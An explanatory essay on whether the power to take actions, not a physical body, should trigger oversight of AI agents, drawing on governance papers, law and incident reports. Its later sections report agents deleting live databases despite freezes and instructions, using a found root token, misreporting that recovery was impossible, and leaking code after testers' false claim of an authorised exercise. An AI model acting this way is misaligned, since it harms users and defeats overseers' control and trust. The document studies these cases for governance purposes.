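# Should the power to take actions, not embodiment, trigger oversight of AI agents?

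## What is the difference between an AI that advises and an AI that acts?

An advisory AI system affects the world only if a person decides to act on its output. An acting system changes something outside itself, such as a bank balance, a database or a motor, without a person carrying out the step. For example, a chatbot that recommends paying an invoice is advising, while software that sends the money is acting. Under one proposal in AI governance, legal and organisational duties of oversight would begin once a system can act, whether or not it has a body.

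An AI that advises and an AI that acts cause harm in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, notes that chatbots often cause harm when users act on the output, for instance by running malicious code that a model has written. An AI that acts can break into a website directly. With an advisory system, a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect, though they may not check carefully.

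Much of the current debate concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and can use tools that affect something outside themselves. The term has no generally accepted definition. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, cites an international report that found around ten. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI's emphasizes completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own processes and tools. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* includes carrying out actions that may affect the environment in its description of agents. A law that relied on the word "agent" would be open to the same disagreement, whereas it is easier to establish whether a system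 can send a payment.

### How text becomes action

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It has no connection of its own to outside systems such as a bank's. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, often through an API, an interface that lets one program use another.

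For example, an assistant with permission to pay bills of up to £1,000 could pay a £480 invoice from a paper supplier as follows.

1. The company's accounting software sends the model an instruction to deal with the day's invoices, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. Each entry on the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. One tool looks up past orders, and another sends payments.
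2. The model produces a call to the look-up tool with the order number in it. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
3. The order matches the invoice. The model produces a call to the payment tool, with the supplier's reference and the amount. No money has moved yet, and the call is only a few lines of text.
4. The software compares the call with the company's rules: whether the supplier is in the register, whether the invoice is still unpaid, whether £480 falls under the limit.
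5. If the call meets the rules, the software, which holds the company's banking credentials, sends the order to the bank's API, and the bank moves the money.
6. The bank's reply, a confirmation or a refusal, goes back to the model as more text. The model then produces another call or a closing message that the invoice is paid.

The check before the payment provides most of the company's protection, but somebody has to build it. *Function calling*, another programmers' guide, from OpenAI, outlines five steps with no check between receiving a call and executing it. It does advise programmers to have their own code fill in any details it already holds. In the payment example, the software would take the supplier's account number from its own register, making it harder for a forged invoice with a fraudster's account number to redirect the money.

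The provider, the organisation that builds an AI system and puts it on the market, sometimes controls the check on whether the system's text becomes an action, rather than the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one form of code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives the result afterwards.

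If the company removes the payment tool from the list, the same model becomes an adviser. It can still recommend paying the paper supplier £480, but no software will make the payment. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell the two arrangements apart. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. Anthropic complains that most policy discussion centres on the model. It sells models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the other parts too, but the payment example supports its point.

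An AI system can act even if its model has no tools. For example, a company could write a script that scans its assistant's recommendations for the word "pay" and sends the money if the word appears. Anthropic's programming guide advises against writing code that searches a model's prose for a decision, and recommends a tool call instead, but a company could ignore this advice.

### An accounts assistant and a vacuum cleaner

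Suppose that a company can choose among four versions of an accounts assistant, all with the same language model inside.

- Version A reads the books and recommends which invoices to pay.
- Version B prepares the payments. Each one waits at an approval step until a person accepts or rejects it.
- Version C pays invoices of up to £1,000 and holds larger ones for a person.
- Version D does what C does and can also run code on the company's computers.

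The company also owns a robot vacuum cleaner that follows fixed routines, such as turning when it meets a wall. The vacuum cleaner has embodiment, a physical body through which it senses and moves, and it depends on actuation, the conversion of a computer's signal into a physical effect. It might do minor damage, such as knocking over a vase.

These machines separate four properties that are easy to confuse.

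| | Has a body | Can change something outside itself | Acts without approval | Contains a capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes, on the floor | Yes | No |
| Version A | No | No | Has no actions to approve | Yes |
| Version B | No | Yes, after approval | No | Yes |
| Version C | No | Yes, through payments | Yes, up to £1,000 | Yes |
| Version D | No | Yes, through payments and code | Yes | Yes |

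An AI system can have both a body and a capable model. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, gives the example of humanoid robots that use language models to handle objects and clear tables. But either can exist without the other, and having a body is a poor guide to how much power a system has. Version C has no body, yet it can empty an account a thousand pounds at a time unless the company also caps the total.

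There is a subtler difference between being able to act and acting without approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's agency, which depends largely on its tools, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe an agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. Like the vacuum cleaner, it has high autonomy and almost no power. An agent with many tools that stops for feedback before each step has much more power but little autonomy.

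An agent's autonomy doesn't depend only on the quality of its model, because users can also change it with a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, a programming agent that by default waits for a person to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone were responsible. These figures cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, so they may not apply to other work, such as accounting.

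Version D differs from version C by only one tool, but the gap between them may be the largest of all. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the possible behaviours of an agent that can execute code "potentially unbounded". Its example is an agent that writes its own program for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the company controls. Version D could bypass its £1,000 payment limit in a similar way, because the limit sits in the software behind the payment tool and would not apply to a script that reached the bank by another path. The granted actions are those a company has explicitly permitted. The reachable actions are everything the system can bring about by combining the granted actions with the systems they touch. Permission mechanisms exist largely to keep these two sets close together. The paper, from March 2026, treats this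 as an emerging concern because most agents that companies then used could not run code freely.

### Five roles for the human

Engineers graded automation long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea vehicles under remote control. Feng and colleagues built their own five-level scale around the part the user plays, from least to most autonomy for the agent:

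- As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
- As a consultant, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking control directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed or when a consequential action needs a signature.
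- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of involvement.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, adopted these roles before making recommendations to the regulator. Its executive summary describes a consultant stage in which the AI recommends and the human decides, which makes the AI sound like the consultant. But in a later chart, which follows Feng and colleagues, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The DRCF uses a different five-step scale, on which "operator" means an AI that handles a whole workflow once a person has authorised it.

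In Version A, the human is normally an operator who requests a recommendation and does everything else, though the wording of the Mills summary would place this version at consultant. In Version B, the human is an approver. Version C is harder to place. For a £480 invoice, the human is an observer in Mills's sense, because the system acts within limits that somebody set in advance. Feng and colleagues reserve the observer role for agents that offer no involvement beyond the off-switch, so on their scale the human who signs off the larger invoices is still an approver.

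Version D falls at the same level as version C, although it can do far more, because the scale measures how much the human takes part, not what the machine can do. In the running example that Feng and colleagues use, the agent's job at every level is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Even at the observer level, where it browses, runs code and writes for as long as it needs, it produces a report. Version A could likewise run unattended every night and deliver its recommendations by morning. The human would then be an observer, but the system would still be advisory. Mills makes a system's regulatory significance depend on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where human approval is required. The five roles address the last two, but not what the system may do.

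Products rarely stay at one point on the scale. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites, in the range from collaborator to approver. They note that a single chat window can provide both answers and autonomous actions on the web, so users may not anticipate which request will have consequences. On business platforms, people configure an agent step by step, but after launch an incoming email or a database change can trigger it with nobody present.

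### Forms of oversight and what sets them off

Some oversight comes before a system runs. Registration gives an authority a record of the system and of who is responsible for it, and licensing forbids its use without permission. Testing is meant to find failures in advance. Feng and colleagues propose combining testing and permission in an "autonomy certificate". An outside body would test an agent and set the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, so a company that upgraded version C to version D would have to apply again.

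Other measures apply while the system runs. Approval steps hold an action back until a person approves it, logs record what happened, and a stop control lets a person halt the system. Kaptein and colleagues observe that approval settles only whether one action is acceptable at one moment, though an earlier step may already have broken a rule, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve anything. A stop control is of little use once a payment has been sent and the recipient refuses to return it. Such a payment is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo it without a loss nearly as large as the harm itself.

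The evidence on current practice is mixed. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none despite running autonomously. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the products. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of these controls may exist but be undisclosed. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not see what customers' systems did with them afterwards.

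An oversight trigger is the fact about a system that makes oversight mandatory. One existing candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends this measure as an imperfect but useful way to pick out models for further scrutiny. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large developers of the most advanced AI instead of particular models or their uses. An action-based trigger depends on which actions a system can take without a person carrying them out.

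The choice of trigger determines which of the company's systems are subject to oversight. A trigger based on embodiment would cover the vacuum cleaner but no version of the assistant. A threshold for training computation or a rule about the model's developer would treat versions A to D alike, because they contain the same model. An action-based trigger would cover versions C and D and leave out version A. Whether it covered version B would depend on whether clicking to approve a payment counts as carrying it out. It would also cover the vacuum cleaner, unless it took account of how much damage a system's actions can do.

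## Why might a physical body matter for regulation?

Some legal scholars have argued that machines with bodies need their own rules, mainly because such machines can injure people. Ryan Calo, a law professor, made an influential version of this argument in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), where he asked which lessons from two decades of internet law would carry over to robots.

### Calo's case for embodiment

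Calo starts by defining a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, a definition on which there is some consensus. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and acts, but the person holding the controls does the processing. Each of the three abilities is a matter of degree.

"Act" is hard to define. Calo's working assumption is that a system acts to the extent that it directly changes its environment, and that merely providing information does not count. This is close to the distinction between systems that act and systems that advise. A robot in the fullest sense has a body, but Calo does not require one. He imagines a room where a projected human figure interacts with visitors, run by software that can order takeaway food on a line of credit. He writes that it would take "a somewhat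 arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts on the world.

Calo then identifies three qualities that distinguish robots from the internet: embodiment, emergence and social valence. Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody predicted, as when a machine finds its own way to complete a task. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. He cites a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot.

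Embodiment matters to Calo because American law had come to limit liability for software. Courts had limited liability for computer failures through the economic loss doctrine, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial harm. In a 1994 case against IBM, for example, a court barred a claim for lost data. Congress protected internet companies further with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users say. These protections encouraged innovation, and lawmakers could justify them because only information was at stake.

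That justification does not apply to physical injury. The economic loss doctrine does not cover such injuries, and courts have allowed claims to proceed when faulty software hurt somebody. The free-speech argument for Section 230 also does little to help a company whose robot runs someone over. Calo therefore expected the arrangement to stop working once software, which anyone can write and share, could control machines that can physically harm people.

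He also saw how victims could go uncompensated. In the United States, strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, generally applies only to tangible products. An encyclopedia that misidentifies poisonous mushrooms does not count as a defective product, and robot software might not either. Emergent behavior could also leave nobody legally responsible. If a delivery robot completes its task in an unexpected way and injures a passer-by, a court may find that nobody intended the injury or could have foreseen it.

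### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin's *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) builds on Calo's article but rejects the idea that a technology has "essential qualities". Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that a technology's important features depend on how people use it, and that this use changes. People might once have said that the essential feature of a cell phone was making calls away from home, but this is no longer its main use. A list of the essential qualities of robots could become outdated just as quickly.

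Balkin finds the term "embodiment" misleading, since computers have always had physical form and a dropped laptop can break a toe. He argues that the deeper issue is harm from a system's programming and its interaction with its surroundings, whether physical, emotional or monetary. Physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of harm. On this account, a body matters partly because of American liability law.

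Balkin also declines to draw a sharp line between robots and AI agents without bodies, noting that algorithms can lock gates, turn on appliances and trade securities. A smart home that controls the heating and orders groceries has both physical and economic effects. Destabilizing a securities market can be catastrophic even if nobody is physically hurt. Cofone (2018) goes further in *Servers and Waiters*, arguing that an AI agent's legal treatment should depend on Calo's other two qualities, emergence and social valence, and not on embodiment at all.

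Balkin's history explains why embodiment caught lawyers' attention, but it does not show that they were wrong to treat injury as special. Payment cannot restore a lost hand the way it can fully restore a stolen bank balance. Calo and Balkin are also concerned mainly with who should pay after something goes wrong, whereas an oversight trigger determines which systems need checks beforehand. The severity of the possible harm is a good reason to treat systems differently when making that decision. A body is one sign that severe harm is possible, though Balkin's example of a securities market shows it is not the only one.

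### Definitions that misfire

A law that applies only to robots has to define them. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast. One of their examples, recounted in Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), is an American cybersecurity statute from the 1980s that used the category "federal interest computers". Its drafters did not foresee how widespread computers would become, so the category now technically includes a surprisingly large number of refrigerators.

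Casey and Lemley recommend that laws "regulate verbs, not nouns", that is, behaviour rather than things. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 took a similar approach. It restricted attempts to get around security measures on ticketing websites, such as tests that screen out automated buyers, and Congress did not try to define a ticket-buying bot. Where the law must distinguish robots from other entities, they would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

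A law that regulates behaviour still needs definitions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that a law defining bots purely by automation would catch vacation responders and scheduled tweets. An action-based trigger could have the same problem, since a vacation responder sends an email without a person carrying out the step. Unlike an oversight trigger, the ticket law prohibits certain conduct but does not identify which systems a regulator should inspect in advance. Casey and Lemley's argument against using "robot" as a legal category is therefore strong, but it only partly supports using the power to act instead.

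In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that included a physical body among the characteristics of "smart" robots. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a common definition of these robots. The characteristics it listed included autonomy gained through sensors or the exchange of data, the ability to adapt to the environment, and "at least a minor physical support". The resolution requested legislation but was not itself binding.

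The physical requirement fits poorly with the reasons for the proposal. According to the Parliament's 2016 draft report, which Cofone quotes, robots become less like simple tools as they become more autonomous, so ordinary liability rules are insufficient. That argument applies equally to an autonomous program that trades securities, yet the definition appears to exclude it. The phrase "minor physical support" is also unclear. All software runs on some hardware, so if a server counts, the requirement excludes almost nothing. If the phrase means something like sensors and motors, the requirement excludes every version of the accounts assistant, including the one that can run its own code.

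### The present case for special rules

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case for rules aimed at AI with a body. They describe embodied AI as the overlap between AI agents and classical robots, and argue that the matter has become urgent because newer models can turn images and instructions into movement. They divide the risks into four groups, most of which have a counterpart in software.

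| Kind of risk | Example with a body | Counterpart without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | An attacker bypasses a robot's safety training and makes it collide with people | Perlo and colleagues see no direct counterpart |
| Informational | A home robot records people as it moves around | Fixed microphones and cameras collect data, and chatbots spread false information |
| Economic | Robots replace manual workers, and their owners gain power | Software replaces some office work |
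| Social | A security robot discriminates, or a person becomes attached to a robot | Software discriminates, and people become attached to chatbots |

Physical accidents can have ordinary causes. A robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not predict that the glass will slide. A model that performed well in simulation may also fail in a real room, a problem researchers call the "reality gap".

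Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of AI in general. Their review of existing policy supports this. It rates how well twelve risks are covered for classical robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents, and finds a significant lack of governance across all three for five of them: labour displacement, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment and large-scale social change. A law specific to robots would therefore leave the same gaps open for software.

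The other gaps have more to do with bodies. Cars mostly stay on roads, but future robots may enter homes, shops and schools, and no certification process covers that range. Consumer-product testing laboratories are used to checking materials and locking mechanisms, not the behaviour of autonomous machines. Few reliable tests exist for what embodied AI can do, and rules for monitoring it after deployment are vague.

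These gaps vary by jurisdiction. In the United States, a proposed federal programme would require participating makers of autonomous vehicles to share details of their development and operation, but it is unclear who would oversee other kinds of robots. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a designated organisation legally responsible while a car drives itself, but home-care robots have no such scheme. The EU has broader rules for machinery, but Perlo and colleagues find them unclear about how anyone would correct a fully autonomous machine.

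They make five recommendations:

- Governments should fund more research on the safety of embodied AI, including better tests.
- National bodies should require certification before deployment, with stricter requirements for an autonomous limousine than for a child's toy.
- Industry should develop standards faster than legislators can, including for "black boxes" that record what a robot sensed before an accident.
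- Policymakers should settle who is liable when a fully autonomous system causes harm.
- Governments should prepare for job losses and other large economic and social effects.

The second recommendation shows that embodiment alone is not enough to guide regulation, even among robots. A toy and a limousine both have bodies, so a regulator must also look at what each can do and where it operates. Certification before deployment may not be enough either. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that discussions at a Singapore summit in May 2026 favoured continuous testing and monitoring over one-time approval.

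Some authorities already treat embodied AI as its own category. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm overview, reports that China adopted a national standards framework for embodied AI in February 2026 and that the city of Hangzhou is developing a tiered classification of products and services. By contrast, the EU's AI Act classifies a robot by its function and where people use it, and does not treat it as high-risk merely because it is a robot.

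### What machinery law requires of robots

Robots were subject to safety law long before the current interest in AI. In the EU, a 2006 directive still governs machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027. The new rules cover emergency stops and hazards ranging from unsafe materials to people getting trapped inside a machine.

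According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, the regulation requires mobile robots to travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider what it will do after it goes on the market. When software makes a decision as part of a safety function, the system must store the related data, for one year according to Perlo and colleagues.

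According to a European Parliament summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories of higher-risk machinery. These include vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour, but not robots as such. Even in a law about physical machines, the strictest procedure depends on the particular danger or on how a safety function works, not just on having a body.

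Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlapped confusingly, for example by setting different periods for keeping records. The EU has since changed the arrangement through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer should not need two separate assessments. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements, which include human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the article numbers in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change.

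From January 2027 until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply to AI in machines, without the detailed AI provisions. Rules elsewhere are more scattered. Freshfields notes that the UK relies on existing product-safety, workplace-safety and sector laws, while in the United States different federal agencies oversee medical devices and vehicles. International standards add guidance on topics such as stopping functions for industrial robots and reliable sensors for service robots.

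### What a body adds

The most obvious risk a physical body adds is injury to people. A robot arm can crush a hand within a second of a bad command, before a supervisor can react. This is a good reason to require guards, limits on speed and force, and an emergency stop within reach, none of which would make sense for a software agent that handles accounts.

A body can also endanger people who never agreed to use the system. A pedestrian has not accepted a delivery robot's terms of service and may not know who operates it. EU drone rules already address this problem, and operators may have to declare that they will not fly over groups of "uninvolved" people. Software can harm outsiders too, for example by paying a fraudster with a client's money. But a robot can hurt people who are simply standing near it, even if no account or business relationship connects them to it.

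Physical harm is often harder to reverse than digital harm. A company can restore a deleted database if it kept a backup, but a spinal injury can leave someone permanently paralyzed. Some digital harm is also irreversible, because nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. Whether an action can be undone is therefore a better test for an oversight rule than whether it is physical.

Finally, a robot that passed every test when new may become dangerous without any change to its code, because its brakes wear down and dirt builds up on its camera. It therefore needs inspection and maintenance throughout its life. Software copied to a second server normally runs as it did on the first. Software agents can still change after testing, through a new model or tool, but checking a robot's code and permissions would not reveal a worn brake.

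A body does not make a system harder to predict. Calo himself observes that small software differences can make two physically identical robots behave very differently. A body can also reduce risk. Perlo and colleagues note that limited battery capacity and range of motion constrain robots but not virtual agents. A robot can also be in only one place at a time, while a company can run thousands of copies of a software agent at once.

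### Physical harm from software

Perlo and colleagues write that virtual AI can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. This claim is hard to defend when an agent can control equipment over a network. Suppose the company with the accounts assistant also runs a packing plant, and gives a software agent access to the plant's control system so that the agent can start and stop a conveyor belt as orders arrive. The agent runs in a data centre in another country.

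One morning the belt stops and orders build up. The agent's data shows that the belt is idle, but not that a worker has reached inside to clear a jam. The agent sends a tool call to start the belt. The control system passes the command to the motor, and the belt catches the worker's arm. The conveyor contains no AI and the agent has no body of its own, but together they cause the kind of injury that makes robots seem to need special rules.

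Ya-Qin Zhang, who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told MLex that software failures could spread to physical systems as AI becomes part of electricity grids and transport. He also warned that outsiders could take control of cars and drones.

Machinery law would still help at the packing plant. A guard that cuts the power when someone opens it would protect the worker from any start command, whether it came from an agent or a colleague. But the guard doesn't limit which machines the agent can reach or require approval before the agent starts one. The EU's rules on AI in machinery may not fill this gap, since they focus on AI that performs a safety function. An agent that a factory adds later to manage orders does not obviously perform one.

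A defender of embodiment could reply that the conveyor became part of the agent's body when the company connected them. But then an agent would gain or lose a body whenever an administrator changed its permissions. An inspector would need to check what equipment the agent could control to find out whether it had a body, and that is already a question about its power to act.

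## Why use the power to act as the trigger, and what would it miss?

The first argument for using the power to act as the trigger is that AI agents can affect the world without a person carrying out their outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that some regulatory frameworks instead assume an AI system affects the world only through its human users.

### What changes when a system acts

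A person who receives a recommendation can reject it. When version A of the accounts assistant recommends paying an invoice, a clerk might remember that the supplier closed last year. Version C would pay the invoice itself. In a small example from *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026), the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct, a personal assistant, to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. If it had only listed restaurants, a poor suggestion would have wasted a few seconds of his time.

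The clerk also limits the pace, because a person who reads every recommendation can handle only so many in a day, whereas software can make hundreds of payments in minutes. This matters most between when a fault appears and when somebody notices it. If noticing takes one working day in a month of twenty, an assistant that makes 100 payments a month will have made five more by then, and one that makes 10,000 will have made 500.

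People can ignore a bad recommendation, but they have to reverse a bad action, and sometimes they can't. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, also recounts how Instinct sent an email for another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, without consulting her. She described the email as innocuous, but she could not have recalled a damaging one. Advice can also have irreversible results if a person follows it.

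An action also gives safeguards a definite point at which to intervene. A model makes a payment by issuing a tool call with a recipient and an amount, and other software can hold the call, check it against a rule or ask a person before any money moves. Advice has no equivalent point. A filter can screen a chatbot's answers for forbidden topics, but it has to interpret ordinary language, and the harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. A limit on daily payments is much easier for a regulator to define precisely than a ban on bad advice.

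### How institutions govern doctors and financial officers

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at powerful professionals. He argues that institutions have governed physicians, judges and financial officers by setting requirements at the point of action, not by monitoring their deliberation. In his main example, an American doctor who wants to prescribe a controlled substance needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each confirmation comes from a separate authority, and none concerns how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

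He proposes the same arrangement for AI agents, in which software would block a high-risk action until independent sources had confirmed the facts the action depends on. An agent could make any plan, but it could not release a new version of a program until the testing system had confirmed that the program passed. This approach is attractive because nobody needs to understand the agent's reasoning. Large models are hard to interpret, while checking whether a licence is valid is fairly easy.

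The history is less one-sided than Salfeld-Nebgen suggests. Medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors for years before they write a prescription. Judges often have to give reasons, and appeal courts can overturn a decision because the reasoning was wrong. A patient may be able to sue a doctor who negligently says a tumour is harmless, even if the doctor prescribed nothing. Institutions attach special checks to consequential acts, but they also control who may give certain kinds of advice and hold advisers responsible for it. The comparison therefore supports extra checks at the point of action, but does little to justify leaving advice unchecked.

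Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. His scheme takes the list of high-risk actions as given, so somebody must still decide whether a £480 payment belongs on it. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each allowed, just as a physician can meet every requirement for a prescription that has an illegitimate purpose.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related weakness. Testers from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to an outside GitHub account that the testers controlled. The company had approved GitHub, a code-hosting site, so checking the destination site would not have revealed the problem.

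### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the lost check and the greater volume combine:

Expected monthly loss = N × p × (1 − c) × h

N is the number of steps a system recommends or takes in a month, p is the chance that a step contains an error, c is the share of errors a person catches, and h is the average loss from an error nobody catches. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

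Suppose version A recommends 100 payments a month and 2% of its recommendations are wrong. The clerk catches 80% of the errors, and each one that gets through costs £500. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × 0.2 × £500 = £200 a month.

Suppose version C makes 10,000 payments a month with the same error rate and no person checking. It makes 200 errors, and the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 × £500 = £100,000, which is 500 times as much. Losing the clerk multiplies the loss by 5, because every error gets through instead of one in five, and the extra volume multiplies it by 100.

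| | Clerk catches 80% of errors | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 payments a month | £200 | £1,000 |
| 10,000 payments a month | £20,000 | £100,000 |

It is debatable how much of the extra volume to attribute to the power to act. A company with 10,000 invoices has to pay them with or without an agent. If it would otherwise have employed clerks to check them all, the fair comparison is between £20,000 and £100,000, and the company can weigh the difference against the clerks' wages. At two minutes a payment, the checking would take about 333 hours a month, roughly full-time work for two people. The full factor of 500 applies only where automation creates the volume, as when an agent places thousands of small advertisements that nobody would have paid a person to place.

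The £20,000 is probably optimistic, since it depends on clerks with 10,000 recommendations to read catching the same share of errors as a clerk with 100. How well people check AI output varies widely with the setting, and c may be the least certain number in the formula.

The average loss also doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. Different clerks tend to make different mistakes, whereas one faulty instruction can spoil every payment an agent makes. If a fault makes all 10,000 payments wrong in 2% of months, and every payment is right in the other months, the expected loss is still £100,000 a month. But it comes as a single loss of £5 million about once every four years. A small company might survive losing £100,000 every month but not £5 million at once.

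The formula does not always give the adviser a lower loss. With 0.4 uncaught errors a month, version A would lose as much as version C if each of its errors cost £250,000. Bad advice about chest pain could do that much damage, unlike a mistake about an ordinary invoice.

### Damage from agents' own actions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on changes was supposed to be in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Neither stopped it, because it could still reach the live database while doing development work.

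According to SaaStr, the agent falsely claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data himself. Replit then changed what the agent could reach by introducing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* described as still in beta testing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, which would make it an advisory system for users who chose that mode.

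A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setting for trying out changes, the agent ran into a credential problem and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the volume contained the live database and Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so one API call deleted both.

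PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Nobody had asked the agent to manage storage. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent found an API token, a digital key, on the user's machine and used it to make the call. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes this as a root token, meaning one with very broad powers. The agent could therefore carry out the deletion even though nobody had knowingly given it that power. Its instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, but this didn't prevent the deletion either.

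Railway already had a suitable safeguard, but only for people. Somebody who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour period. The change protects customers from any agent, whatever its model or instructions, which is good evidence that checks can be attached to actions.

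*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a third case, reported by Mandiant and Google Cloud, in which the number of actions caused the damage. A financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its ledger and could read from and write to its billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted value, a formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

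The calls averaged about $3 each, so a person approving them one at a time might have seen nothing alarming. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends a limit on total spending that halts an agent before the next call. He also argues that the task required permission to read the ledger and, at most, to propose corrections. The company needed the equivalent of version A or B of the accounts assistant, but had installed something closer to version C, without the payment limit.

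Agents can also lose money through a series of ordinary decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

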